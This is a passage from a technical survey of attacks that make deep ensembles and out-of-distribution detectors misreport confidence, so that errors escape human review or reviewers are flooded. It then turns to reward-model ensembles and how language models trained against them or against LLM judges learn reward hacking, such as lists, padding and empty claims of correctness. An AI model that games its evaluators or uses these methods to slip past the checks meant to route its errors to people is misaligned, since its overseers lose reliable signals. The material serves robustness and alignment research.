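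## Attacks on the confidence of deep ensembles and on out-of-distribution detectors

An attacker can sometimes succeed by raising an ensemble's confidence in an answer that is already wrong. Suppose the bank's five networks misread a smudged 3 as an 8 with an average confidence of only 60%, so the cheque goes to the clerk. A forger who raises the confidence to 99% gets the wrong digit accepted. This usually takes a smaller change to the image than making the networks misread a clear 3, because the image does not have to cross a decision boundary.

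### Reversing the order of right and wrong answers

Many systems send their least confident predictions to a person. Galil and El-Yaniv, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), attack this ordering. Their method, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), makes a classifier more confident of its wrong answers and less confident of its right ones. For a deep ensemble, the confidence $\kappa(x)$ is the members' average probability for the predicted label. ACE treats each image as follows:

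1. It computes $\eta=\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\kappa(x)\big)$, the direction in which the confidence rises.
2. It replaces $x$ with $x-\varepsilon\eta$ if the predicted label is right, and with $x+\varepsilon\eta$ if it is wrong.
3. It keeps the result if the classifier still predicts the same label. Otherwise it halves $\varepsilon$ and repeats step 2, and after 15 failures it leaves the image unaltered.

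Step 3 keeps the classifier's accuracy the same, so a bank that monitors accuracy will not notice the attack. Suppose the classifier reads four scans correctly with confidences between 0.90 and 0.97, and a fifth wrongly with a confidence of 0.70. A clerk who checks only the least confident answer finds the error. If ACE lowers the four to about 0.80 and raises the fifth to 0.90, a clerk who starts with the least confident answer has to check all five to find it.

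The attacker has to know which of the model's predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to judge this, or raising the confidence of one useful label, such as "approve" at a lender, whether or not it is correct. A black-box attacker computes the gradient on source models and queries the target only for its labels.

The researchers measured the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate on accepted images over all levels of coverage. They attacked an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy stayed at 77.61%. The table gives this area, multiplied by 1,000, for black-box attacks.

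| Largest change per colour value | Source models are also ResNet50s | Source models have other designs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| 0.0005 | 82.7 | 74.6 |
| 0.005 | 279.1 | 182.1 |
| 0.05 | 381.0 | 290.8 |

For a classifier with this accuracy, a perfect ordering would score about 27, a random one 224 and the worst possible one 559. A change of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 is just over one of 255 brightness levels. With matching source models, a change of this size meant that rejecting images by the ensemble's confidence left more errors on average than rejecting them at random would have. With source models of other designs, the ensemble kept about a quarter of its advantage over random rejection. The smallest change in the table is about an eighth of a brightness level, so saving the image in an ordinary image file, which stores only whole levels, would probably erase it.

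A white-box attack that changed inputs by 0.005 raised a deep ensemble's area under the risk-coverage curve about eightfold, which means its ranking of predictions by confidence was close to the worst possible. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked EfficientNet, a single network, in the same way, almost all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

ACE takes only one step, so it is probably weaker than it could be. With matching sources, a change of 0.05 did slightly less damage than one of 0.005 at every coverage above 45%, and Galil and El-Yaniv expect an iterated version to correct this. However, the table assumes that the attacker alters every image. Someone who controls the bank's scanner could do this, but a forger can usually alter only the cheques they submit, and gains only from the half of ACE that raises confidence in wrong predictions.

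A network trained to decide which inputs to reject can still be attacked. SelectiveNet has a separate output for this decision. In a white-box test on CIFAR-10, one version was wrong on 0.67% of the images it accepted before the attack. This error rate rose to 7.72% when ACE targeted the rejection output and to 8.29% when ACE targeted only the ordinary confidence score, so an attacker may not need to target the rejection output.

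### Making the members agree on their current answer

The overconfidence attacks that Ledda and colleagues described in 2023 do not require the true labels, because they lower the uncertainty of every image. The most direct version minimises the variance between members,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|p_m(x+\delta)\big\|^2-\big\|\bar p(x+\delta)\big\|^2,$$

where $p_m$ is the list of member $m$'s probabilities and $\bar p$ is their average. This is the same score that the dropout detector of 2017 used. In practice they minimised its logarithm, which worked better, perhaps because it keeps very small gradients from rounding to zero.

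The alternative, which they call the stabilizing attack, pushes all the members towards the label $c$ that the average prediction already favours:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\ln\bar p(c\mid x+\delta).$$

If the average probability across five members is 0.99, no member's probability can be below 0.95, so the variance must be small. The stabilizing attack also lowers the total entropy, but the variance attack may not.

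Ledda and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 steps of PGD, and neither lowered the networks' accuracy. The stabilizing attack usually reduced uncertainty more. They also ran an attack that aims for the most likely wrong label, and the variance rose until the label changed, then fell. An attacker who saves the first misclassified image therefore has one on which the members still disagree.

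To test the detectors on unfamiliar images, the researchers mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of object. The networks had learned only the CIFAR-10 classes, so every prediction about the other 900 images was wrong, and a perfect detector would reject those images first. Without an attack, deep ensembles and dropout networks both did reasonably well. As the researchers altered the unfamiliar images more, the systems began to reject the familiar images first. If a detector rejected all 600 familiar images first, it would have rejected 40% of the total, and its predictions for all the remaining images would be wrong.

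They also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Minimising the variance left the edges of objects uncertain, because the label has to change there. Pushing every pixel towards the most common label, usually the background, removed uncertainty across the whole image. In a medical scan, such an attack could hide a tumour and leave no uncertain region for a doctor to examine. The paper shows only two examples and calls its results on this task preliminary.

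### Why the two studies rank ensembles differently

Ledda and colleagues concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust method they tested, which surprised them. Galil and El-Yaniv had found that ensembles resisted ACE better than a single ResNet50 did, and that larger ensembles resisted it better than small ones. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Galil and El-Yaniv | Ledda and colleagues |
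|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Ensemble size | Five in black-box tests, several sizes in white-box tests | Five |
| Compared with | One ordinary network | Dropout, and a network that measures distances |
| Attack | One step | 150 steps, white-box |
| Largest budget in white-box tests | 1.3 brightness levels | 8 brightness levels |
| Goal | Confidence up for errors, down for right answers | Uncertainty down for every image |
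| Main measure | Order of right and wrong answers | Variance and entropy |

The difference in baselines alone could explain the conflict, because an ensemble can resist attack better than one ordinary network and worse than dropout. Ledda and colleagues did not include a plain single network, so their ranking cannot contradict the claim that an ensemble improves on one. The overlapping results support this explanation, since Galil and El-Yaniv also found dropout somewhat more resilient than the plain confidence score of the same network. Under a black-box attack with a change of 0.005, the area for VGG16 was 188.9 with dropout and 207.8 without. The distance-based network, called DUQ, compares an image's features with a learned centre for each class.

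With changes limited to 8 levels, the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to about $10^{-6}$ and that of networks trained with dropout to about $10^{-4}$. Randomness probably explains much of this difference, because the ensemble's members are fixed, while a dropout detector draws new runs that the attacker has not optimised against. But both values are far below the 2017 dropout detector's threshold of 0.02, so a detector with a similar threshold would accept the altered images in either case.

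If the members' gradients point in different directions, a single change has to be larger to move them all, so the ensemble helps most when the budget is small. The black-box results of Galil and El-Yaniv fit this explanation. With ResNet50 sources and a change of 0.005, the area was 436.9 for one ResNet50 and 279.1 for the ensemble. With a change of 0.05, the areas were 456.6 and 381.0, a gap about half as large.

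Ledda and colleagues also expect larger ensembles to be more robust, so the two papers don't conflict on size. Neither reports a size at which the attack stops working. The evidence favours five networks over one if attackers can make only tiny changes, but it gives no reason to trust the five networks' confidence against a white-box attacker with a budget of 8 levels.

A better test would run the same iterated attack on one, five and twenty networks and on dropout, and measure both the ordering and the variance. It should also calibrate the single network, because Gillis and Trappenberg report that the apparent advantage of ensembles narrows, even on ordinary data, once the individual members are calibrated.

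### Unfamiliar images that look familiar

A classifier reduces an image to a much shorter list of numbers, its features, before choosing a label. Many detectors of unfamiliar images use only these features. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, showed that this gives an attacker a general way past such detectors. They started with an unfamiliar image, such as a chest X-ray, and searched for a small change that gives it the same features as a familiar one:

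$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|f(x_{\text{out}}+\delta)-f(x_{\text{in}})\big\|^2 .$$

One attack altered an X-ray so that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computed almost the same 512 features for it as for a picture of Santa Claus. The same attack targeted the features of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, starting from an X-ray, a CT scan or random noise. In most cases the features differed by less than 0.1% of the largest feature. A detector based on the largest predicted probability then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.65. Any other score computed from the same features would also fail, because the features are nearly identical.

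A linear network shows why such matches exist. If it maps 150,528 colour values to 512 features, the input can change in at least 150,016 independent directions without changing the features. Five such networks together produce 2,560 features, which still leaves at least 147,968 directions that change none of them. Adding members therefore does not rule out an X-ray that matches a familiar picture in every network. But this count doesn't measure how large the change to the X-ray must be, and Liang and colleagues did not test ensembles.

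They suggest that a detector could instead rebuild the image from its features and compare the result with the input. An X-ray altered to have the features of a Santa Claus picture would be rebuilt as Santa Claus, and the difference would expose the attack. They left this test to future work. An attacker who knew about the comparison would also try to make the rebuilt image match the input.

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked ensembles with unfamiliar images. Their method raises the probability of the label the system already rates most probable, much like the stabilizing attack. The system rejects an image if its confidence is below 0.9, and the table gives the share of unfamiliar images it rejects. Networks trained on MNIST digits were tested on letters, with a budget of 0.1, and networks trained on CIFAR-10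 were tested on house numbers, with a budget of 0.016, or about four brightness levels.

| | Letters, unaltered | Letters, attacked | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 39% or 43% |
| Ensemble, weaker adversarial training | 60% | 44% | 93% | 65% |
| Ensemble, stronger adversarial training | 65% | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
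| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

SNGP is a single network with a Gaussian process as its last layer. The paper gives two different figures for the deep ensemble on attacked house numbers. Even without an attack, the ordinary ensemble accepted about half of the unfamiliar images at this threshold.

The ensembles' small losses are weak evidence of robustness, because Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles with only one step and the other systems with ten. They used one step because the adversarially trained ensembles had learned from one-step attacks. This difference also makes the comparison unfair to SNGP.

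The single step probably also explains why the attack on house numbers weakened as its budget grew. When the budget rose from about 4 levels to 8 and then 16, the share that the ordinary ensemble rejected rose from 39% to 59% and then 76%. The average entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.68 nats, compared with 0.45 before any attack. A larger budget cannot weaken the best attack, because an attacker who may change each value by 16 levels may also change it by only 4. The rejection rate under the best attack at 16 levels is therefore at most 39%, and the higher figures come from a step that went too far. Iterating the attack or trying several step sizes would have avoided this. Zeng and colleagues instead suggest that different datasets have different best budgets.

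The adversarially trained ensembles did not show this pattern on house numbers. The more strongly trained one rejected 90%, 80% and 70% as the attack budget grew. This looks like real protection against one-step attacks, but the test contained only unfamiliar images. The ensemble may just be less confident about everything, in which case it would also reject more ordinary photographs at the same threshold.

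### Two detectors instead of one

In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked detectors that were much stronger on ordinary images. These were large networks trained on a big collection of photographs and then on CIFAR-100. On the difficult task of telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, the best had an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with about 0.96 for people.

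The main score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features $z$ are from the nearest class:

$$s(x)=\min_k\ (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector for class $k$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within a class. The relative version subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all classes. Fort combined two networks by averaging their scores, then followed the gradient of that average to make 128 CIFAR-10 images score as in-distribution. The table gives the AUROC before the attack and after changes of at most one brightness level.

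| | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after | Relative, before | Relative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.969 | 0.698 |
| Convolutional network with transformer | 0.970 | 0.549 | 0.971 | 0.685 |
| Both | 0.979 | 0.687 | 0.977 | 0.786 |

Combining the detectors improved both scores, and using the relative distance improved them further. The paper misprints the smallest loss as 9.05 percentage points; its own figures give 19.05. In about 21% of pairs, even the best combination ranked an out-of-distribution image with an invisible alteration as more familiar than an unaltered in-distribution image.

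A stronger attack would probably do more damage. Fort's search moved each value by at most 0.0003 per step, so it needed at least 13 steps to change a value by one brightness level. He recorded the score at about that point, whereas PGD would have kept searching within that limit. The relative distance helped less on house numbers, which are easier to tell from CIFAR-100 images. On these images, a single detector's AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.345 with the ordinary distance and from 0.972 to 0.432 with the relative one.

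The networks enlarge each CIFAR image from 32 to 384 pixels per side before processing it, and these results depend on whether the attacker alters the image before or after that step. When Fort altered the enlarged image, the AUROC of a single Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.980 to 0.413, but it fell only to 0.931 when he altered the original, because he had 1/144 as many pixels to change. A bank that shrinks every scan before passing it to the networks might therefore gain some protection, at least against tiny changes.

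### Detectors added to a trained network

A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained network without changing it. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 of these detectors on a different task. They altered familiar images to make the classifier mislabel them, and checked whether the detectors flagged the altered images as unfamiliar. The attacks were static, meaning they were designed without taking the detector into account. The table shows the AUROC of four detectors for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The patch attack changes only part of the image, but can change the pixels there by any amount.

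| Detector | PGD | PGD on a patch | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Nearest training images | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

PGD pushes images well past the decision boundary, so a detector that uses the largest class probability ranks altered and ordinary images in the wrong order in 96% of pairs. The same detector does better against DeepFool, which stops at the boundary.

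Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate and found that only the two Mahalanobis scores even partly detected the attacks. Some of their other figures need checking, because the published table gives the same numbers for two networks. The ResNet-50 results are not affected.

The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 1.00 against PGD, but when Fort attacked the same kind of score directly, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.41. Passing a static test is therefore little evidence that a detector will withstand an attacker who knows how it works, although failing one is enough to rule a detector out. Lorenz and colleagues accept that adaptive tests are useful but do not consider passing them the ultimate goal for these detectors, whose main purpose is to catch natural changes in the data.

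### Exhausting the person who answers

An attacker can also raise a model's uncertainty, so that the system flags inputs for review that it could have handled. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give the example of a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model's uncertainty about a patient is high. An attacker with no medical knowledge can overload the hospital by raising the model's uncertainty about every patient.

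Their underconfidence attack pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all $C$ labels:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\ln p(k\mid x+\delta).$$

The attack on sampled networks in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) has the same objective if the attacker chooses equal probabilities as the target distribution.

With two labels, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so to raise it the attacker has to move the image only as far as an ordinary attack that barely changes the label. Raising a disagreement score requires affecting even fewer of the networks, because it can be enough for one in five to confidently predict a different label. Out-of-distribution detectors have the same weakness. When Fort ran his attack in reverse, a tiny change gave a familiar picture of a crab a score typical of unfamiliar images.

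Such an attack can also let errors through. Suppose the bank processes 100,000 cheques a day and its clerks can check 1,000 of them. An attacker submits 1,000 scans with very high disagreement scores. If the clerks check everything above the old threshold, honest customers have to wait. If the bank raises the threshold so that the clerks can keep up, they spend all 1,000 checks on the attacker's scans, and other customers' doubtful cheques go through unchecked. Limiting how many scans each customer can submit would help only if the attacker cannot open many accounts.

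An attacker may want to avoid such an obvious surge. Ledda and colleagues describe work by Obadinma and colleagues on attacks against calibration. One of these attacks gives each image a random confidence. This does less damage than pushing every score to an extreme, but the scores look more natural, so a bank that monitors their distribution is less likely to notice.

### Whether adversarial training protects the uncertainty

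Adversarial training makes it harder to change a network's label. Ledda and colleagues argue that it also makes the uncertainty harder to change, even though the designers did not train for this. Their theory covers two labels, A and B. Let $z$ be the true probability of A for a given input, and let $\beta$ be the largest amount by which an attacker can shift the network's probability in either direction. During adversarial training, the attacker always lowers the probability of the correct label, so the expected loss is

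$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the network's probability for A on the unaltered input. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1).$$

If $z=0.95$ and $\beta=0.2$, the network learns to output 0.77 instead of 0.95, and its entropy is 0.54 nats instead of 0.20. Adversarially trained networks should therefore be less confident than the data justify. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an overconfidence attack must raise the confidence of these networks by more.

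However, this caution alone does not prevent overconfidence. An attacker who can raise the probability by 0.2 moves it from 0.77 to 0.97, which is above the true value of 0.95. The formula gives the same outcome for any likely label with $z<1$ and any positive $\beta$ below one half. Protection has to come from training that makes $\beta$ small. The theory also assumes unlimited data and a training process that reaches equilibrium.

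Ledda and colleagues tested 23 publicly available networks that other researchers had adversarially trained, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. For each of 8,000 test images per dataset, they raised the entropy as far as they could, lowered it as far as they could, and recorded the difference. They used 150 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the average difference was between 0.34 and 0.92 nats, out of a possible 2.30, for 14 of the 15 networks. The other network had the smallest difference of all, 0.15 nats, but the researchers mark this figure as unreliable because the network's design masks gradients. On ImageNet, the average difference was between 1.35 and 2.27 nats, out of a possible 6.91. The overconfidence attack made only nine of the 23 networks overconfident on average.

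A network could resist attacks on its predicted labels and still be vulnerable to attacks on its uncertainty. The CIFAR-10 network with the largest difference in uncertainty, 0.92 nats, still classified 64% of images correctly under standard attacks. Another network classified only 52% correctly, but its difference was 0.34 nats. Part of that stability comes from its low confidence, since its uncertainty was very high even on unaltered images.

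All 23 networks were adversarially trained, so the study includes no ordinary network. Ledda and colleagues instead compare the results with their 2023 study, in which small changes to unfamiliar images made ordinary networks rank them as more familiar than any CIFAR-10 image. They ran a similar test on six of the robust CIFAR-10 networks, with ten new kinds of object from CIFAR-100 and with MNIST digits as the unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC as a range for five of these networks and separately for the sixth.

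| | New objects, unaltered | New objects, attacked | Digits, unaltered | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks | 0.82–0.84 | 0.64–0.68 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Sixth network | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Five of the networks kept some ability to recognise new objects under attack, but the sixth, the one with the difference of 0.92 nats, ranked most of the altered images as more familiar than ordinary ones. The five had difficulty even with unaltered digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. The ordinary single network in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.91 on images that differed this much from its training data, although that test used other datasets. Adversarial training may therefore make networks somewhat less accurate at detecting natural unfamiliar images while making them more resistant to altered ones.

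Galil and El-Yaniv reached the opposite conclusion about adversarial training when they tested ACE on one adversarially trained network and found no significant robustness. The two results are compatible because ACE only has to change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a robust network has a confidence of 0.60 in a right answer on one input and 0.55 in a wrong answer on another. Lowering the first by 0.03 and raising the second by 0.03 reverses their order, though the change in entropy is small. Adversarial training that pushes confidences closer together can make such reversals easier.

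There is even less evidence for ensembles. The 2024 study by Ledda and colleagues measured only the entropy of single networks, partly because few adversarially trained Bayesian models are available. Zeng and colleagues used adversarially trained ensembles, but only tested a single-step attack on their average confidence. No experiment covered here shows how far an iterated attack could lower the disagreement between adversarially trained members. Running one would require only the variance objective from 2023 and an ensemble like those Li and colleagues trained in 2025. Without a certified detector, which comes with a proof covering every small change to an input, a bank should at least run this kind of test before it relies on such an ensemble to call the clerk.

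## Reward-model ensembles under optimisation

Ensembles can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. Developers want language models to write responses that people like, but asking people about every response would cost too much. They therefore train a network, called a reward model, to score responses, using pairs in which people have picked the better response. Best-of-n selection samples $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

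Both methods favour good responses, but they also favour responses that the reward model overrates. In overoptimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if its members overrate different responses.

### Two cautious scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the members' average score $\bar r$ with two more cautious scores. One is the lowest score that any member gives, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

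$$R_{\text{low}}(y)=\min_i r_i(y),\qquad R_{\text{pen}}(y)=\bar r(y)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(y)-\bar r(y)\big)^2 .$$

Here $r_i(y)$ is the score that member $i$ gives response $y$, and $k$ is the number of members. Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot how to stop a cheque, and four reward models score three possible responses. The last column uses $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | True quality | Members' scores | Average | Lowest | Penalised average |
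|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0 | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Fluent, but about credit cards | 0.5 | 6.0, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.21 |
| Long list without the answer | 0.5 | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

Of the first two responses, the one about credit cards has the higher average score, because one member greatly overrates it. Both cautious scores rank the correct response higher. But all three rules rank the long list above both responses. Every member overrates the list by about the same amount, so its variance is as low as that of the correct response.

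Taking the lowest score across the ensemble gives a guarantee much like that of the lowest-probability rule for mixtures. If, for every response, at least one member does not overrate it, then the chosen response is at least as good as its lowest score. This assumption fails for the list, which every member overrates.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. With equally weighted members it is

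$$\tilde r(y)=-\beta\ln\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i(y)/\beta}\Big).$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the average, and a very small one gives the lowest score. The penalised average is the first two terms of the formula's series expansion, with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. This approximation is poor when one member's score is far from the rest. For the credit-card response, the full formula with $\beta=1$ gives 1.21, while the penalised average is below the lowest member's score. The penalty can therefore also reject a good response just because one member scores it too high.

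### The first results

Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of people, to choose the better response in each training pair. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seed, on these pairs. In one version they reversed 25% of the choices, because human raters often disagree. They then sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt.

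Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when the preference labels were noisy. With noisy labels, optimising the plain average still led to overoptimisation, but optimising either of the two cautious scores did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious scores reduced it but did not eliminate it on their own. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model's probabilities move away from their original values. With the cautious scores, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

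These results may be too favourable to ensembles. The gold model both labelled the training data and scored the outcome, so the data contained random errors but no systematic ones. Human labels may contain systematic errors, such as a slight preference for longer answers, that every ensemble member can learn.

### Different pretraining or only different fine-tuning

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on a large collection of text and fine-tuning it on people's choices. The ensemble members in the first study all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether sharing a pretrained model matters. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model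 with five different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

These 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged once one of them was used to select the responses. Choosing the summary that a 3-billion-parameter model scored highest out of 64 for each Reddit post raised that model's average score from 0.67 to 2.88. The gain was 89% as large when models with the same pretraining scored the chosen summaries, and 76% as large when models with different pretraining did. Two models gave the same summary the highest score 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they did not.

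The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected response above an ordinary one. Each ensemble has five members and uses their average score.

| | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning only | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million parameters | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
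| Assistant's answers, 3 billion parameters | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries, pretraining the members differently more than doubled the ensemble's gain. Cautious scoring had a smaller effect. For the best summary ensemble, using the members' lowest score reduced the result from 90.0% to 88.3%, and subtracting the standard deviation reduced it to 89.5%. Comparisons between two responses determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so the lowest score means little if the members' constants differ. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the scores near zero.

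Under reinforcement learning, even ensembles whose members had different pretraining could overoptimise. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty lowered the quality score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for an ensemble with the same pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for one with different pretraining. With larger members, the ensembles with different pretraining showed no such fall. But the judge model that produced these scores was trained on the same human choices as the ensemble members. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more overoptimisation, so the first judge probably shared some of the members' errors.

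### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that, after training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the goal was to make news summaries factually consistent, they became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less that could contradict the article.

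Training on a single member usually had the same effects as training on the ensemble. Three of the five members, each used alone, led to about as many lists as the whole ensemble did, so an error does not have to affect every member equally to survive averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the responses far from the human data, into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

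*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no rule can find such errors from the scores alone. Each score is $r_i(y)=q(y)+e_i(y)$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e_i$ is the member's error. Adding any amount $h(y)$ to the quality and subtracting it from every error leaves all the scores unchanged. The four scores for the long list are therefore also consistent with it being an excellent answer, and only outside evidence, such as a person's judgement, can show whether it is.

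They also bound the damage from choosing the best of $K$ responses. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the average score overstates the quality of the chosen response by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

in expectation, where $v$ limits the variance of the error in the average score. The bound assumes that large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve. Going from 64 responses to 12,500 raises it by only half. As in Bernardino and Aparicio's model, adding members reduces only the part of $v$ that comes from separate errors.

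In Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four reward models and judges reduced the error variance only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. If the errors of every pair are equally correlated, the correlation is 0.56, and adding more such members could never reduce the variance more than 1.8 independent ones would. Both 1.5 and 1.8 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another judge, whose own noise looks like an error that all the members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, optimising against it leads to the language model that is best for the biased average, not for the true reward.

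Cautious scoring barely improved answer selection in a test on 120 school mathematics problems with 32 answers each. Selecting answers by the five members' average score gave a correct answer to 10.0% of the problems. Selecting by their lowest score or by the penalised average gave 10.8% in each case, one more problem. The best single member reached 7.5%.

### Larger models and longer training

Large reward models also overrate strange responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that a target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored as low as possible. According to human raters, the target gave a worse response the higher score in 100% of the tests when it had 27 billion parameters, 83% when it had 70 billion and 79% when it had 340 billion. The 27-billion-parameter model overrated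 responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest overrated text without punctuation.

This search looks for responses on which the two reward models disagree, so an ensemble containing both could have caught many of the responses it found. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses responses that all members overrate. They also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and quality among ordinary responses, so penalising disagreement on those responses may mostly add noise. Retraining the reward models on the overrated responses let reinforcement learning continue for two to three times as many steps before quality fell. This worked better than ensembles that averaged their members' scores or subtracted the standard deviation from that average, but the process took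 three times as much computation as ordinary training.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested longer training against ensemble members from different developers. A 4-billion-parameter language model solved mathematics problems, and four language models, including the one in training, judged whether each answer was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of their probabilities for "Yes". This rule is already cautious, since three judges giving 0.99 and one giving 0.01 produce the same reward as four judges all giving 0.31.

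Accuracy rose at first, but after long training it fell while the reward kept rising. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most judges accepted even when the answer was wrong. In runs with a single judge, these included empty claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Including the correct answer in 1% of the judge's prompts largely prevented the collapse in these runs. The study did not test using the lowest judge's score as the reward.

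Errors that transfer between judges seem common, as they are between image classifiers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which training against one judge raised the pass rate from that judge without improving accuracy, and the errors also fooled judges from other model families. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), language-model judges often gave a positive verdict to very short texts that contained no solution.

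Ensemble members can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When a majority vote of five judges set the reward, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Using the lowest score instead could make this worse, because one doubtful judge would be enough to reject a correct answer.

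### Cheaper members

Most designs that need less compute share one pretrained network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives a single reward model three output layers and reports gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. Other designs train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each member. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters prevented overoptimisation better than separate output layers did. *RewardUQ* (2026) also describes members made with dropout.

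These members all have the same pretraining, so the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they will share more errors than separately pretrained members would. Combining public models from different developers makes it unnecessary to pretrain new ones, but Rentschler and Roberts did this and their ensemble still failed.

### How this search differs from an attack on pixels

An attacker who alters an existing input has to stay within a perturbation budget, but a language model can write any text because it has no original response to stay close to. This makes the search for responses that fool a reward model much more effective. Bukharin and colleagues fooled the three large reward models in 13% to 20% of the tests when they only replaced words with synonyms, far less often than when they trained a language model to write freely.

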